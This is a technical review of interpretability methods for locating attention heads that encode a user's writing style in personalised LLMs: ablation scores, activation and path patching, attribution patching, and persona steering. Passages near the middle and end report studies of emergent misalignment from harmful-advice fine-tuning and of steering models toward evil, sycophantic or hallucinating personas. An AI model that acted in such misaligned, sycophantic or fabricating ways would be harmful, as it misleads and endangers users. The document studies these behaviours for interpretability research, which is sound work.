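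The same change in a logit can also have very different effects on the loss. Suppose masking a general-purpose head lowers the logit of "ok" by 1 under both profiles. With the student's profile, the probability of "ok" falls from 0.90 to 0.77, and the loss rises by 0.16 nats. With the professor's profile, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.14, and the loss rises by 0.79 nats. The double difference is −0.63, even though masking the head changed the logit equally in both cases. Calculating the double difference on log-odds as well as loss would reveal this, since the log-odds fall by 1 under both profiles.

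A better choice of u′ can solve much of the topic problem. Liu, Qiu and colleagues developed a suitable method in *Less Is Personal* (September 2026), though they used it to choose which records to put in a prompt rather than to test heads. They wanted to know whether a record helps because this user wrote it or because it would be a useful example no matter who wrote it. For each record, they look for three records by other users that match it in task, subject, relevance to the request, length and date.

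The Preference Heads study matches records without considering how the other users responded. For a journalist's story about a library closure, it would look for similar stories by other journalists, whatever headlines they chose. It then replaces the original record with the matched one, keeps the rest of the profile the same, and compares the log-likelihood of the user's real text under the two profiles.

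In tests with Qwen3.5-9B across six LaMP tasks, the user's own profile raised the log-likelihood by 0.041 per token over an empty profile. Content-matched replacements from other users raised it by 0.024, and random replacements by 0.012. The personal part of the benefit is therefore 0.029 when measured against random replacements, but only 0.017 against matched ones. Much of a profile's benefit apparently comes from good examples on the right subject, and a head that carried such examples would get a high PCS.

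A researcher could apply this to heads by building u′ from other students' posts about football and exams. If masking a head still raised the loss more with the student's own posts than with the other students' posts, subject matter would be a less likely explanation.

Liu and colleagues found three suitable matches for only 87.5 per cent of the records, so their comparison leaves out the most unusual ones, which may be the most personal. They also stress that they measured how replacing records affects one fixed model and are not making a causal claim about users.

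Matching records by subject is also harder when studying style. A news record contains an article and a headline, so a researcher can match the articles and let the headlines vary. LaMP's tweet records and the student's posts contain only the tweet or post itself, so matching them by subject has to use the same text that carries the style. A researcher could match neutral summaries of the posts instead, but the choice of summariser might then determine what counts as content.

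### Whether each user has different heads

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the heads separately for individual users and compared the top-K sets by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Most pairs of users had an overlap near zero, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model depends on different heads for different users.

Two random sets of heads would also have an overlap near zero. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so if K is 50, two random sets share 50 × 50 / 1,024 = 2.44 heads on average. Together they contain 100 − 2.44 = 97.56 different heads, so the expected overlap is about 2.44 / 97.56 = 0.025. About 8 per cent of random pairs would share no heads. We would therefore expect the reported overlap whether users really had different heads or the rankings were mostly noise.

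When a user has few texts, noise could well determine which heads score highest. Suppose that random differences between texts give each head's score a standard error of 0.01 nats. Even if no head had any effect, about 50 of the 1,024 would score above 0.017 by chance. These heads would be sparse and irregularly placed, and they would differ from one user to the next. The overlap between users would be easier to interpret alongside a split-half check, which compares two rankings of the heads based on different texts by the same user.

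The low overlap gives Zhang and colleagues one good reply to the objection about general-purpose heads. Those heads should matter for every user. If just 10 of them were in every user's top 50, any two users would have an overlap of at least 10/90, or 0.11. The near-zero overlap suggests that the individual rankings contain few such heads.

But this reply works only if the individual rankings are reliable. If they are mostly noise, that could also have pushed the general-purpose heads out of the top 50. The reply also doesn't cover the heads that the researchers select for whole clusters, where averaging over many users reduces noise and lets general-purpose heads rise in the ranking. And even reliable differences between users might reflect what they write about rather than how they write.

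Another of the study's arguments for stable rankings is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the sets of heads selected at different values of K and found more overlap as K grew, which they interpret as a sign that the top heads are consistently preserved. But if the sets come from one ranking, each larger set contains all the smaller ones, even if the ranking is random. Any ranking would therefore give an overlap of 10 / 20 = 0.5 between the top 10 and top 20 heads, and 90 / 100 = 0.9 between the top 90 and top 100.

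### Random-head controls

The comparison with random heads should provide the strongest evidence for the selected heads. Zhang and colleagues report that replacing the Preference Heads in DPS with the same number of randomly chosen heads consistently lowered performance across tasks. They also tried random masking patterns of the same sparsity, which gave unstable results that varied by task. They give no scores for either control.

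The Preference Heads study compares its heads with random weights and random masks using maps of the model instead of scores. The Preference Heads form a sparse, uneven pattern, while the random weights and masks look diffuse, as expected of random choices. The maps show how the heads are distributed, but scores are needed to measure how much the choice of heads improved the text.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses a more informative version of this control in a study of everyday reasoning. For each number of ablated heads, up to half of those in the model, it draws five random sets of the same size, excluding the top-ranked heads. Five draws give some idea of how much the results vary with the choice of random heads. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a single draw could by chance contain several heads that the model badly needs.

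If the unpublished scores favour the Preference Heads by a wide margin, Zhang and colleagues could fairly say that PCS finds heads with a special influence on these tasks, and that merely disturbing the model doesn't produce the same improvement. The margin would not show that the influence has to do with the user, because heads that matter for all text would also do better than random heads, most of which matter very little. A more demanding comparison would use heads with an equally high PCS but a double difference near zero. If those heads improved personalisation just as much, the user-specific part of the explanation would be unnecessary.

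The comparison with DeCoRe is a partial substitute, since DeCoRe masks heads selected for a different purpose. DPS does better in 10 of the 15 rows of the results table and worse in 5, including all three for scholarly titles. This suggests that the choice of heads matters, and that copying from the prompt is more useful for titles than what the Preference Heads contribute. But DeCoRe's retrieval heads could also carry information from a user profile, so they are not a neutral control.

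The study also leaves out a simpler test of its central claim, since its tables contain no scores for text that a model wrote with its Preference Heads masked and no steering. PCS shows that masking makes the user's words less probable under teacher forcing, but not whether the student's announcement would lose its lower case and exclamation marks.

### Human and model judges

Zhang and colleagues had annotators compare 100 pairs of news headlines, each with one headline from DPS and one from CAD. The annotators saw the journalist's profile and the article, but not which method had produced each headline. They chose the headline that better matched the profile while staying relevant, fluent and accurate, and the majority vote decided each pair. DPS won 40 pairs and CAD won 34.

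If the other 26 were ties, DPS won 54 per cent of the decided cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 65 per cent. If the annotators had no real preference between the two methods, a split at least this uneven would occur about 56 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.56). DPS would have needed to win about 46 of the 74 decided cases to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

The human result is thus compatible with no difference, a moderate advantage for DPS, or a small advantage for CAD. A larger evaluation by Liu and colleagues gave a clear result. They compared their method with PURPLE on 200 headline cases and asked separately about faithfulness to the task and consistency with the user's style. On style, their method won 61.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.7 per cent.

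Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the DPS and CAD headlines from 1 to 5:

| Quality | CAD | DPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.97 | 4.45 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | 4.51 | 4.83 | 0.32 |
| Match with the user's preferences | 3.63 | 3.93 | 0.30 |
| Style | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.29 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.08 | 4.21 | 0.13 |

DPS was ahead on all five qualities. Its largest lead was in relevance, and it gained slightly more in fluency than in style. If the Preference Heads encoded only the user's habits, we would expect the largest leads in style and the match with preferences. A general improvement fits better with heads that help the model write good headlines for anyone, or with a rival method that makes headlines worse.

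## Swapping activations between users: activation patching

A high Preference Contribution Score shows that a model needs a head to predict the student's text, but the head may perform the same computation for every user. Activation patching tests more directly what a head contributes for a particular user. A researcher copies the head's output from a run with the student's profile into a run with the professor's, then checks whether an announcement in the student's style becomes more likely. If the head computes the same thing for both users, copying its output has no effect.

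### Three runs and two directions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic method. For the seminar announcement, the three runs are:

1. **Source run.** The model reads the student's posts and the request, and the researcher stores every head's output.
2. **Target run.** The model reads the professor's emails and the same request, and the researcher records how strongly it favours each style.
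3. **Patched run.** The model repeats the target run, but one head's output comes from the source run. The later layers respond to the altered residual stream.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head. Zhang and Nanda used short prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. If copying a component's activation changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component probably helps the model connect a landmark with its city.

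Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Denoising copies the student's activation into the professor's run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the student's style. Noising copies the professor's activation into the student's run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain that style. Noising is the resample ablation described earlier, with the replacement taken from another user's prompt.

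A patch can therefore add one user's style and remove the other's at the same time. A third profile, written in plain prose, helps separate the two effects. If the student's activation makes the model less formal in the professor's run but has no effect in the plain run, the patch probably removed the professor's formality rather than adding the student's informality.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies each head's output just before the output matrix, so each patch replaces only one head's output, even in models whose heads share keys and values.

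### Measuring how much of the style a patch restores

The test needs a score for how strongly the model favours one style over the other. One option is to write the same announcement twice, as "ok so seminar's friday now!!" and as "I regret to inform you that Thursday's seminar will now take place on Friday." The researcher feeds both to the model by teacher forcing and calculates a margin:

M = log p(student-style reply) − log p(professor-style reply)

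*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, compares whole answers in this way. It then calculates the share of the gap that a patch recovers:

R = (M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target)

Suppose the margin is 1.2 with the student's profile and −0.8 with the professor's. When the researcher copies one head's output from the student's run into the professor's, the margin in the professor's run rises to −0.3. That is an increase of 0.5, a quarter of the 2.0 gap between the two runs, so R is 0.25.

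Two quite different changes can produce the same R. Each log-probability in the invented figures below is averaged per token so that the longer reply doesn't dominate the margin. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) also uses per-token averages.

| Run | Student-style reply | Professor-style reply | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's profile | −1.4 | −2.6 | 1.2 |
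| Professor's profile | −2.6 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Professor's profile, head A patched | −2.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Professor's profile, head B patched | −2.6 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Patching either head recovers a quarter of the gap, but patching head A makes the student's wording more likely, while patching head B only makes the professor's wording less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the margin simply by damaging the model, since the target run starts out favouring the other answer. Researchers should report both log-probabilities along with the margin.

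R is also unreliable when the gap is small. If two students write so similarly that their margins differ by only 0.04, a random change of 0.02 looks like a recovery of 50 per cent. Haseeb and Tahir leave out cases where the gap is 0.01 or less, and treat the margins themselves as their main measure.

Plain probabilities would be a worse choice than log-probabilities because they can hide a head that lowers the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences that contain two names and should be completed with one of them. One head was known to make the right name less likely. That name had an average probability of 0.03 in the target run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. The head's effect was −0.022, which didn't reach their detection threshold of about −0.027, but the difference between the two names' logits revealed the head. The problem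 would be worse for style, because a whole announcement in the student's style has a tiny probability under the professor's profile.

### Redundant heads and heads that work only together

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 when the profile lacks capitals and 0 otherwise. Both output 1 for the student and 0 for the professor. The effect of patching head A depends on how the later layers use the two outputs:

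| Rule in the later layers | Student's A copied into the professor's run | Professor's A copied into the student's run |
|---|---|---|
| Write informally if either head outputs 1 | Becomes informal | Stays informal |
| Write informally only if both heads output 1 | Stays formal | Becomes formal |
| Add the two outputs | Moves halfway | Moves halfway |

The first rule describes redundant heads like those in the earlier toy model. Disrupting one head has no effect, but restoring one works because a single 1 is enough. The backup heads behind some self-repair are a real example.

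The results reverse under the second rule. Restoring head A alone does not bring back the informality, because head B still outputs the professor's 0, but disrupting head A alone removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can happen when a later head depends on an earlier one.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses all three rules and concludes that disrupting components can find all those that follow the second and third rules, while restoring components can find all those that follow the first and third. Nobody knows in advance which rule a model uses for a user's style, so a search for style heads should include both kinds of patching.

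Even if patching one head restores the style, that head may not produce it alone. Suppose a head in layer 10 detects the missing capitals and a head in layer 25 uses this to favour lower-case words. The layer-25 head's output in the student's run already depends on what the layer-10 head detected, so copying it into the professor's run could restore the lower case even though the layer-10 head there is still processing the professor's emails.

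Adding up the effects of separate patches can also be misleading. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring MLP layers together and compared the peak effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Ten heads that each recover 3 per cent of a style gap might therefore recover much more than 30 per cent together, or less if they are redundant.

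*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) has a sensible way to choose a group of heads. It patches each of 1,152 heads separately on one set of examples to rank them, then patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together on a second set to choose the group's size. It then tests the chosen group once on a third set, so heads that ranked highly by luck don't inflate the final result. But two heads that have an effect only when patched together would still rank near the bottom in the first step.

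### Profiles that do not line up

Patching normally copies an activation from one position to the same position in another run. This works for landmarks because researchers can choose names with the same number of tokens and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The student's thirty posts and the professor's ten emails differ in length and in almost every word, so the same position usually holds unrelated tokens in the two runs, which was also a problem for mean ablation.

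Several existing ways of handling such mismatches suit user profiles poorly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. This prevents a code error, but the copied positions can still be unrelated. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process real and invented drug names, keeps only prompts with identical token lengths, which leaves 168 sets. The same rule would exclude nearly every pair of real users.

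*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another count as the same place. A user profile could have spans such as "first word of a post" and "closing punctuation". These spans help researchers average results across prompts, but they would still have to decide how to copy activations from a one-token span into a three-token span.

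Style is also spread across many tokens. One missing capital could be a typo, and only repetition across the posts shows a habit. Patching a head at a single token in the profile may therefore have no effect, even if the head is important. It makes more sense to patch at positions where the model has already gathered information from the whole profile.

The request is one such place, since its tokens can be identical for both users. In experiments on film recommendations, Yan and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the query because it "already integrates every preceding turn". They used patching to identify relevant layers, not individual heads. In the announcement example, a patch at this token most directly affects the opening word. When the model writes later words, its heads can attend to the professor's emails again.

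*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows how to combine prompt patching with free generation. It patches whole attention or MLP layers while the model reads the prompt, then lets the model write without patches, because patching during writing would copy the stored prompt activations onto every new token. An automatic checker then tests whether the answer follows an instruction. A study of style could patch single heads at all the request tokens and then count capitals and exclamation marks in the announcements.

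### Patching while both runs read the same reply

The most practical solution is to patch the response instead of the profile:

1. Give the model the student's posts, the request and the reply "ok so seminar's friday now!!", and store each head's outputs at the reply tokens.
2. Give it the professor's emails, the same request and the same reply.
3. Repeat the second run, copying one head's outputs from the first run at every reply token. Include the last token of the request, because the model predicts "ok" there.
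4. Do the same with the professor-style reply, then calculate the margin and R.

The reply tokens match one to one even though the profile tokens don't. Trimming the profiles to the same number of tokens also puts the reply at the same position in both prompts. A full search of 1,024 heads in one direction takes two source runs, two target runs and 2,048 patched runs for each pair of users.

Under teacher forcing, the reply itself reveals the style, and this design also reduces that problem. A head that copies the lower case from "ok so seminar's" produces nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little. Heads with large effects should mostly be those whose output depends on the profile. The profile may still matter mainly for the first few words, so researchers should also report results token by token.

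If a head acts only while the model reads the posts, the design can detect its influence only indirectly, through later heads that collect its information at the reply tokens.

Haseeb and Tahir patched activations between models instead of between users. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In each fine-tuned model, they selected five heads and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's while both models read the same text. When the patched model generated text freely, both models read what it had written so far.

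| Share of misaligned replies | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of heads chosen from the same layers as the selected heads. The selected heads clearly mattered, although the test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each.

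Haseeb and Tahir also copied the five heads' outputs into the original model and measured how far its activations moved towards the fine-tuned model's direction for misalignment. The activations moved by about 22, 48 and 52 per cent of the full difference. The two tests use different measures, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. But the pattern is what we would expect if the heads were important for the behaviour but not sufficient to produce all of it.

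With two users, free generation would take about twice as much compute as usual, because a second run with the student's profile would also have to process each new word.

### When a patch carries topic

Comparing two replies with the same facts partly controls for topic. A head that makes "seminar" more likely raises the log-probability of both replies, so much of its effect cancels in the margin between them.

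Topic can still affect the margin indirectly. If a model has learned that people who post about football tend to write informally, a head that carries "football" from the student's posts could make the informal reply more likely without carrying the student's style. A useful test would be to copy the head's activation from a third user, who writes about football in formal prose, into the professor's run. If this also favours the informal reply, the head is probably carrying the topic.

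The edited profiles suggested earlier also work for patching. If one run uses the student's original posts and the other uses the version with normal capitals and punctuation, a patch traces only the student's capitalization and punctuation habits. Changing capitals can change how the model splits words into tokens, so patching at the reply tokens is still safer.

The choice of edit is likely to affect which heads appear important. In their name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda looked for three heads that copy the right name into the answer. Patching found at most one of them when they replaced the repeated name in the sentence, but nearly all their methods found all three when they changed the other names instead. Similarly, patching between posts that differ in capitalization might reveal different heads from patching between posts that differ in vocabulary, and neither set would represent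 the student's whole style.

An edited prompt should still be natural text. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, but Zhang and Nanda found that this can disturb heads in ways that normal prompts don't. In the intact runs, the three name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Swapping the names instead left the heads working normally on the new sentence.

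### Personas that differ by one word

Two studies have patched heads between prompts that describe different personas or roles. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) avoided the alignment problem by using prompts that differ in only one or two tokens. They tested 16 single-token identities by telling Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that it was, for example, "a good student", "a bad student" or "an Asian student". The model then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

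The researchers compared ten pairs of identities, two of which included the neutral "helpful assistant". For each pair, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the first identity and wrongly with the second, leaving 71 to 300 questions per pair. They then copied activations from the run with the first identity into the run with the second and measured how much the logit of the correct letter rose relative to the average logit of the four letters.

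Patching had consistently large effects in MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11. In the first MLP layer, patching only the identity token had almost as large an effect as patching every token. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers add meaning to words such as "good" and "Asian", and that the middle attention layers then use this information to influence the answer.

Poonia and Jain patched individual heads only in this one small model. Eight heads had a strong positive effect on the correct answer, and four had a strong negative one. Five of the eight are in layers 9–11. Several of the twelve also attended more than usual to racial identities. When they replaced the early MLP activations for a racial identity with those for a word like "good", this extra attention fell sharply.

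These heads help explain a tiny change in behaviour. On average, the negative identities lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.0027 compared with the positive ones, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The model answered 272 questions correctly only as a good student and 245 only as a bad student, a net difference of 27 questions out of about 14,000.

Poonia and Jain kept only the questions whose answers changed, which probably included many on which the model was nearly undecided. The heads may simply tip such close decisions. The changes aren't pure noise, though. Replacing "good" with "bad" changed whether 517 answers were right, while replacing it with "sharp", which is closer in meaning, changed only 143.

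### Role descriptions with larger effects

In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined prompts that change behaviour much more. Some prompts described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reliable search assistant that can rank passages accurately, for instance, and others as a clumsy one that ranks them wrongly. The model then judged whether a passage was relevant to a search query. On one test set, ranking quality under the negative descriptions ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 depending on the wording, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

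Their template always had the same number of tokens, so the positions matched. They patched between ten pairs of positive and negative descriptions, with 100 examples per pair, and measured the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". Information about the role was at first concentrated on the words that described it, then reached the task instruction in the middle layers and the last token of the prompt in the higher layers. Patching the query or the passage had almost no effect.

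No single head restored much of the difference. The highest score was 0.124, for head 24 in layer 14 at the last token. At the tokens that described the role, the highest score was 0.056. The large effect on behaviour therefore doesn't seem to pass mainly through one head, although redundancy and interactions between heads make single-head scores hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues then ablated the ten highest-scoring heads for each part of the prompt. With negative roles, the model mostly became less confident in the correct answer, as they had expected. With positive roles, its confidence sometimes rose slightly. Ablating the heads chosen at the last token generally had the largest effect, while ablating those chosen at the query and passage positions had little. The patching scores helped to find influential heads, but what those heads contribute to the role remains unclear.

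Neither study tests free-form style. The prompts state the persona outright, and a model may use different heads to infer a style from writing samples. The output is a single letter or a "Yes" or "No", so it has no tone or sentence structure that a patch could change. The studies still suggest that patching one head at a time may have only small effects, even when the instruction is explicit and its tokens are easy to locate.

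### Following a connection between two heads

Ordinary patching changes the residual stream that all later layers read, so it doesn't show which later heads use the information. Path patching limits the change to one connection. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes recording the signal an earlier head sends to a later one in the source run, then giving it to only that later head in an otherwise unchanged target run.

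In the example with heads in layers 10 and 25, this would test whether the layer-25 head uses the layer-10 head's information about missing capitals. If changing only that connection restores much of the student's style, the signal passes through the layer-25 head. If it restores little, but an ordinary patch of the layer-10 head restores a lot, the information must mostly take another route.

Testing every connection would take a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and in each pair the earlier head could influence the later one's query, key or value. Path patching is therefore better suited to a few heads that another test has already identified.

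User profiles also pose a problem because the student's missing capitals appear in different places from another user's. *InversionView* (2024) discusses the same problem in a task where a model counts characters. The relevant characters appear in different places in each input, so a map based on fixed positions doesn't work. A researcher can ignore positions, which hides how the information moves, or make a separate map for every input, which takes far more work.

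### Estimating patches with gradients

Neel Nanda described a cheaper approximation in *Attribution Patching* (2023). Instead of replacing each head's output in a separate run, the researcher estimates the effect from the slope of the margin:

estimated change in M = (a_source − a_target) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the head's output, and ∂M/∂a measures how the margin responds to very small changes in a during the target run. The researcher can get an estimate for every head at once from one source run, one target run and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes. If there are two replies, the researcher repeats this for each one.

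The estimate can be badly wrong if the margin doesn't change linearly with the head's output. Suppose a head outputs 0 for the professor and 2 for the student, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of output until the output reaches 0.5, then stays flat. The slope at 0 predicts a rise of 2.0, from −0.8 to 1.2, which would recover the whole gap. A real patch raises the margin by only 0.5, to −0.3, and recovers a quarter of the gap.

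Attribution patching can also miss a head that a real patch would find. This happens if the margin doesn't change until the head's output passes 1, because the slope at 0 is then zero. Calculating the slope in the student's run as well might reveal the head, because its output there is already above 1.

*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, tried a related approximation for the connections between components. The components selected this way didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough, so the study used full activation patching instead.

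The approximation is still useful for shortlisting heads in a search over 1,024. A researcher could take the 50 heads with the largest estimates and patch each one in both directions. With two replies, this takes 200 patched runs for each pair of users instead of 4,096, which makes it practical to test many more pairs.

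## Steering candidate heads: what amplification adds to the evidence

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced for another user. In steering, a researcher takes a direction that separates two styles and adds it, at any chosen strength, to the model's activations while the model writes. If pushing one head's output in that direction makes the seminar announcement more informal, the head can control the style, but the model may not normally use that head to set it.

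### Adding a difference in means

The most common steering vector is a difference in means. The researcher records activations at one place in the model for texts with a trait and for texts without it, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

At every new token, the researcher then adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that place:

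h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a number α, to the residual stream, the output of an attention layer or the output of one head. Suppose a head's output averages (3, 1) for informal announcements and (1, 2) for formal ones, and v is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 1, steering changes an output of (1, 2) to (3, 1), the informal average, so the edit is much like a patch. With α = 5, it changes the same output to (11, −3), which the head may never produce on its own.

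### Three heads for six prompted personas

Izawa and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied this method to six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). For each persona, they wrote or borrowed five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its absence, and combined them with 20 questions to get 200 responses. For instance, one "passionate" prompt allows exclamation points and its counterpart forbids them. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses.

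GPT-4.1-mini scored responses to 20 other questions for the trait and for coherency, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Three human annotators agreed with its ranking of paired responses about 92 per cent of the time on both measures, but these pairs were easy to rank because one response scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

To find the relevant layer, the researchers calculated persona vectors before and after every attention and MLP layer and compared their directions by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually in the early layers, sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and hardly at all after that. When the researchers steered one layer's output at a time, the personas became substantially stronger only at these two attention layers, except that layer 19 worked best for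 hallucination in Qwen.

Within a layer, they ranked heads by a Head Contribution Score:

sᵢ = (vᵢWᵢ) · v_layer

Here vᵢ is the difference in means for the output of head i, Wᵢ is that head's slice of the output matrix, and v_layer is the persona vector of the whole attention layer's output. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so the scores add up to the squared length of v_layer. In a toy layer with three heads, A contributes (2, 0), B (1.5, 1) and C (−0.5, 0), which makes v_layer (3, 1). The scores are 6 for A, 5.5 for B and −1.5 for C, which add up to 10. Head C's score is negative because its contribution opposes the persona vector, and Izawa and colleagues call such heads anti-correlated.

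For all six personas, heads 3, 5 and 28 ranked highest in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 ranked highest in Llama's layer 14. These are the Style Modulation Heads. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a head's vector, identified the same heads.

For one steering condition in Llama, the appendix lists heads 0, 24, 29, 30 and 32 of layer 14. Heads 0 and 32 cannot both be right, because each layer has 32 heads, numbered either 0 to 31 or 1 to 32. The paper also refers to "head 28" in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 heads per layer, and this suggests that it counts from 1. If so, the 0 is a mistake, and anyone repeating the work in software that counts from 0 would find "head 32" at index 31.

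The appendix also shows that the heads are less universal than the main text suggests. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Heads 3, 5 and 28 may still rank highest within layer 20 for that persona, but layer 20 was not the best layer for controlling it.

### Removing and steering the three heads

To test whether the heads are necessary, Izawa and colleagues zeroed the heads' outputs at all prompt and response tokens, with the persona specified in the system prompt. In Qwen, they removed high-scoring heads from layer 20, then also removed those from layers 15 and 19, and finally those from layers 24 and 18, where steering had had little effect. The trait score fell sharply over the first three layers and hardly changed over the last two. Llama showed the same pattern over its own layers. Removing random heads caused no such fall, but that comparison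 covers only Qwen.

This is good evidence that high-scoring heads matter for prompted personas. It is weaker evidence that three heads "independently govern" them, since the researchers went on to remove heads from two other layers. Coherency and scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, remained stable. The researchers report no loss of instruction following for layers 20 and 15, but do not say the same of layer 19. The instruction-following result matters because removing a head that helps the model obey its system prompt would also lower the trait score.

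The steering experiments compared five places to intervene: the residual stream after the MLP layer, the residual stream after the attention layer, the attention layer's output, the three heads, and the three heads plus anti-correlated ones. Each experiment either added the vector under a neutral prompt or subtracted it under a persona prompt, so six personas gave 12 conditions per model. Each method's score is the average trait strength (or suppression) it can reach while coherency stays at 80 or above.

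The three heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The residual stream after attention did better in the other three Llama conditions, which strengthened the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The table covers four cases in which the researchers added the vector. It uses a second version of the score, from the appendix, which is usually lower.

| Where the vector goes | Qwen, humorous | Qwen, evil | Llama, humorous | Llama, hallucinating |
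|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after MLP | 10.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| Residual stream after attention | 12.4 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 33.0 |
| Attention output | 13.3 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 24.9 |
| Three heads | 40.8 | 2.3 | 47.1 | 25.6 |
| Three heads and anti-correlated heads | 12.4 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 |

The advantage is large for humour. For the evil persona in Qwen, no method achieved much while the text stayed coherent, and for the passionate persona, every method except the last scored at least 90. The hallucination figures need care because the coherency judge gives full marks only to answers without hallucinations, so a response that shows this trait strongly must lose coherency points.

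Izawa and colleagues' results support a better trade-off between persona and coherency, but not a perfect one. When they strengthened harmful personas, steering the three heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction following more than steering the residual stream did. On the conference's page for the paper, they overstate their results to general readers by saying that the method controls the persona while "perfectly preserving" clear and logical writing.

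The Style Modulation Heads method had less favourable results in an independent test. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models as a rival to its own method. The table shows how much each trait changed from the unsteered model, and a larger fall is better. The comparison method adds a difference-in-means vector at every layer.

| Trait to reduce | Method | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-8B |
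|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Style Modulation Heads | −68% | −93% | −12% |
| | Every layer | −75% | −82% | −79% |
| Positive sentiment | Style Modulation Heads | −12% | −32% | −23% |
| | Every layer | −60% | −45% | −53% |
| Sycophancy | Style Modulation Heads | +2% | −6% | −1% |
| | Every layer | −8% | −27% | +2% |

Only one of the nine results for the heads is clearly better than steering every layer. Tallini and colleagues stayed within the range of strengths published by Izawa and colleagues, and they attribute the weak effects to this range and to the restriction to one layer. Stronger steering might have had more effect. None of the methods they tried reduced sycophancy in Llama-8B, so that failure is probably due more to the task than to the heads. Still, the method doesn't reliably find three heads that control whatever trait a researcher chooses.

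In larger models, steering can work at several layers rather than one. In gemma-3-12b-it, Izawa and colleagues could strengthen personas by steering the attention output of any of six layers between 18 and 28. In layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had the highest contribution scores, but steering head 2 was also effective. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token, layers 27, 32 and 39 were effective, and the best layer depended on the persona. In that model, a head's contribution score only imperfectly predicted the effect of steering it. Searching only the best layer would miss effective heads in both models.

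### From prompted personas to individual users

The study gives reasonable evidence that a few heads in each of two mid-sized models help turn an instruction such as "be humorous" into humorous text. The student's style differs from what the study tested in three ways.

The prompts name the trait, as in the patching studies of personas and roles, whereas the model has to infer the student's style from the posts. Personas are also broader than a user's habits, and some are hardly styles at all, since hallucination concerns whether the facts are true and sycophancy concerns whom the model agrees with. A direction that separates jokes from serious answers may be much easier to find than one that separates two informal students.

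Finally, the two averages behind each persona vector come from different responses, so a head's high contribution score could partly reflect its reaction to jokes the model has already written. Probes on finished texts have the same problem. Patching while both runs read the same reply avoids it. The ablation and steering results do show that the heads influence what the model writes, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether a head helps produce the style or reacts to it.

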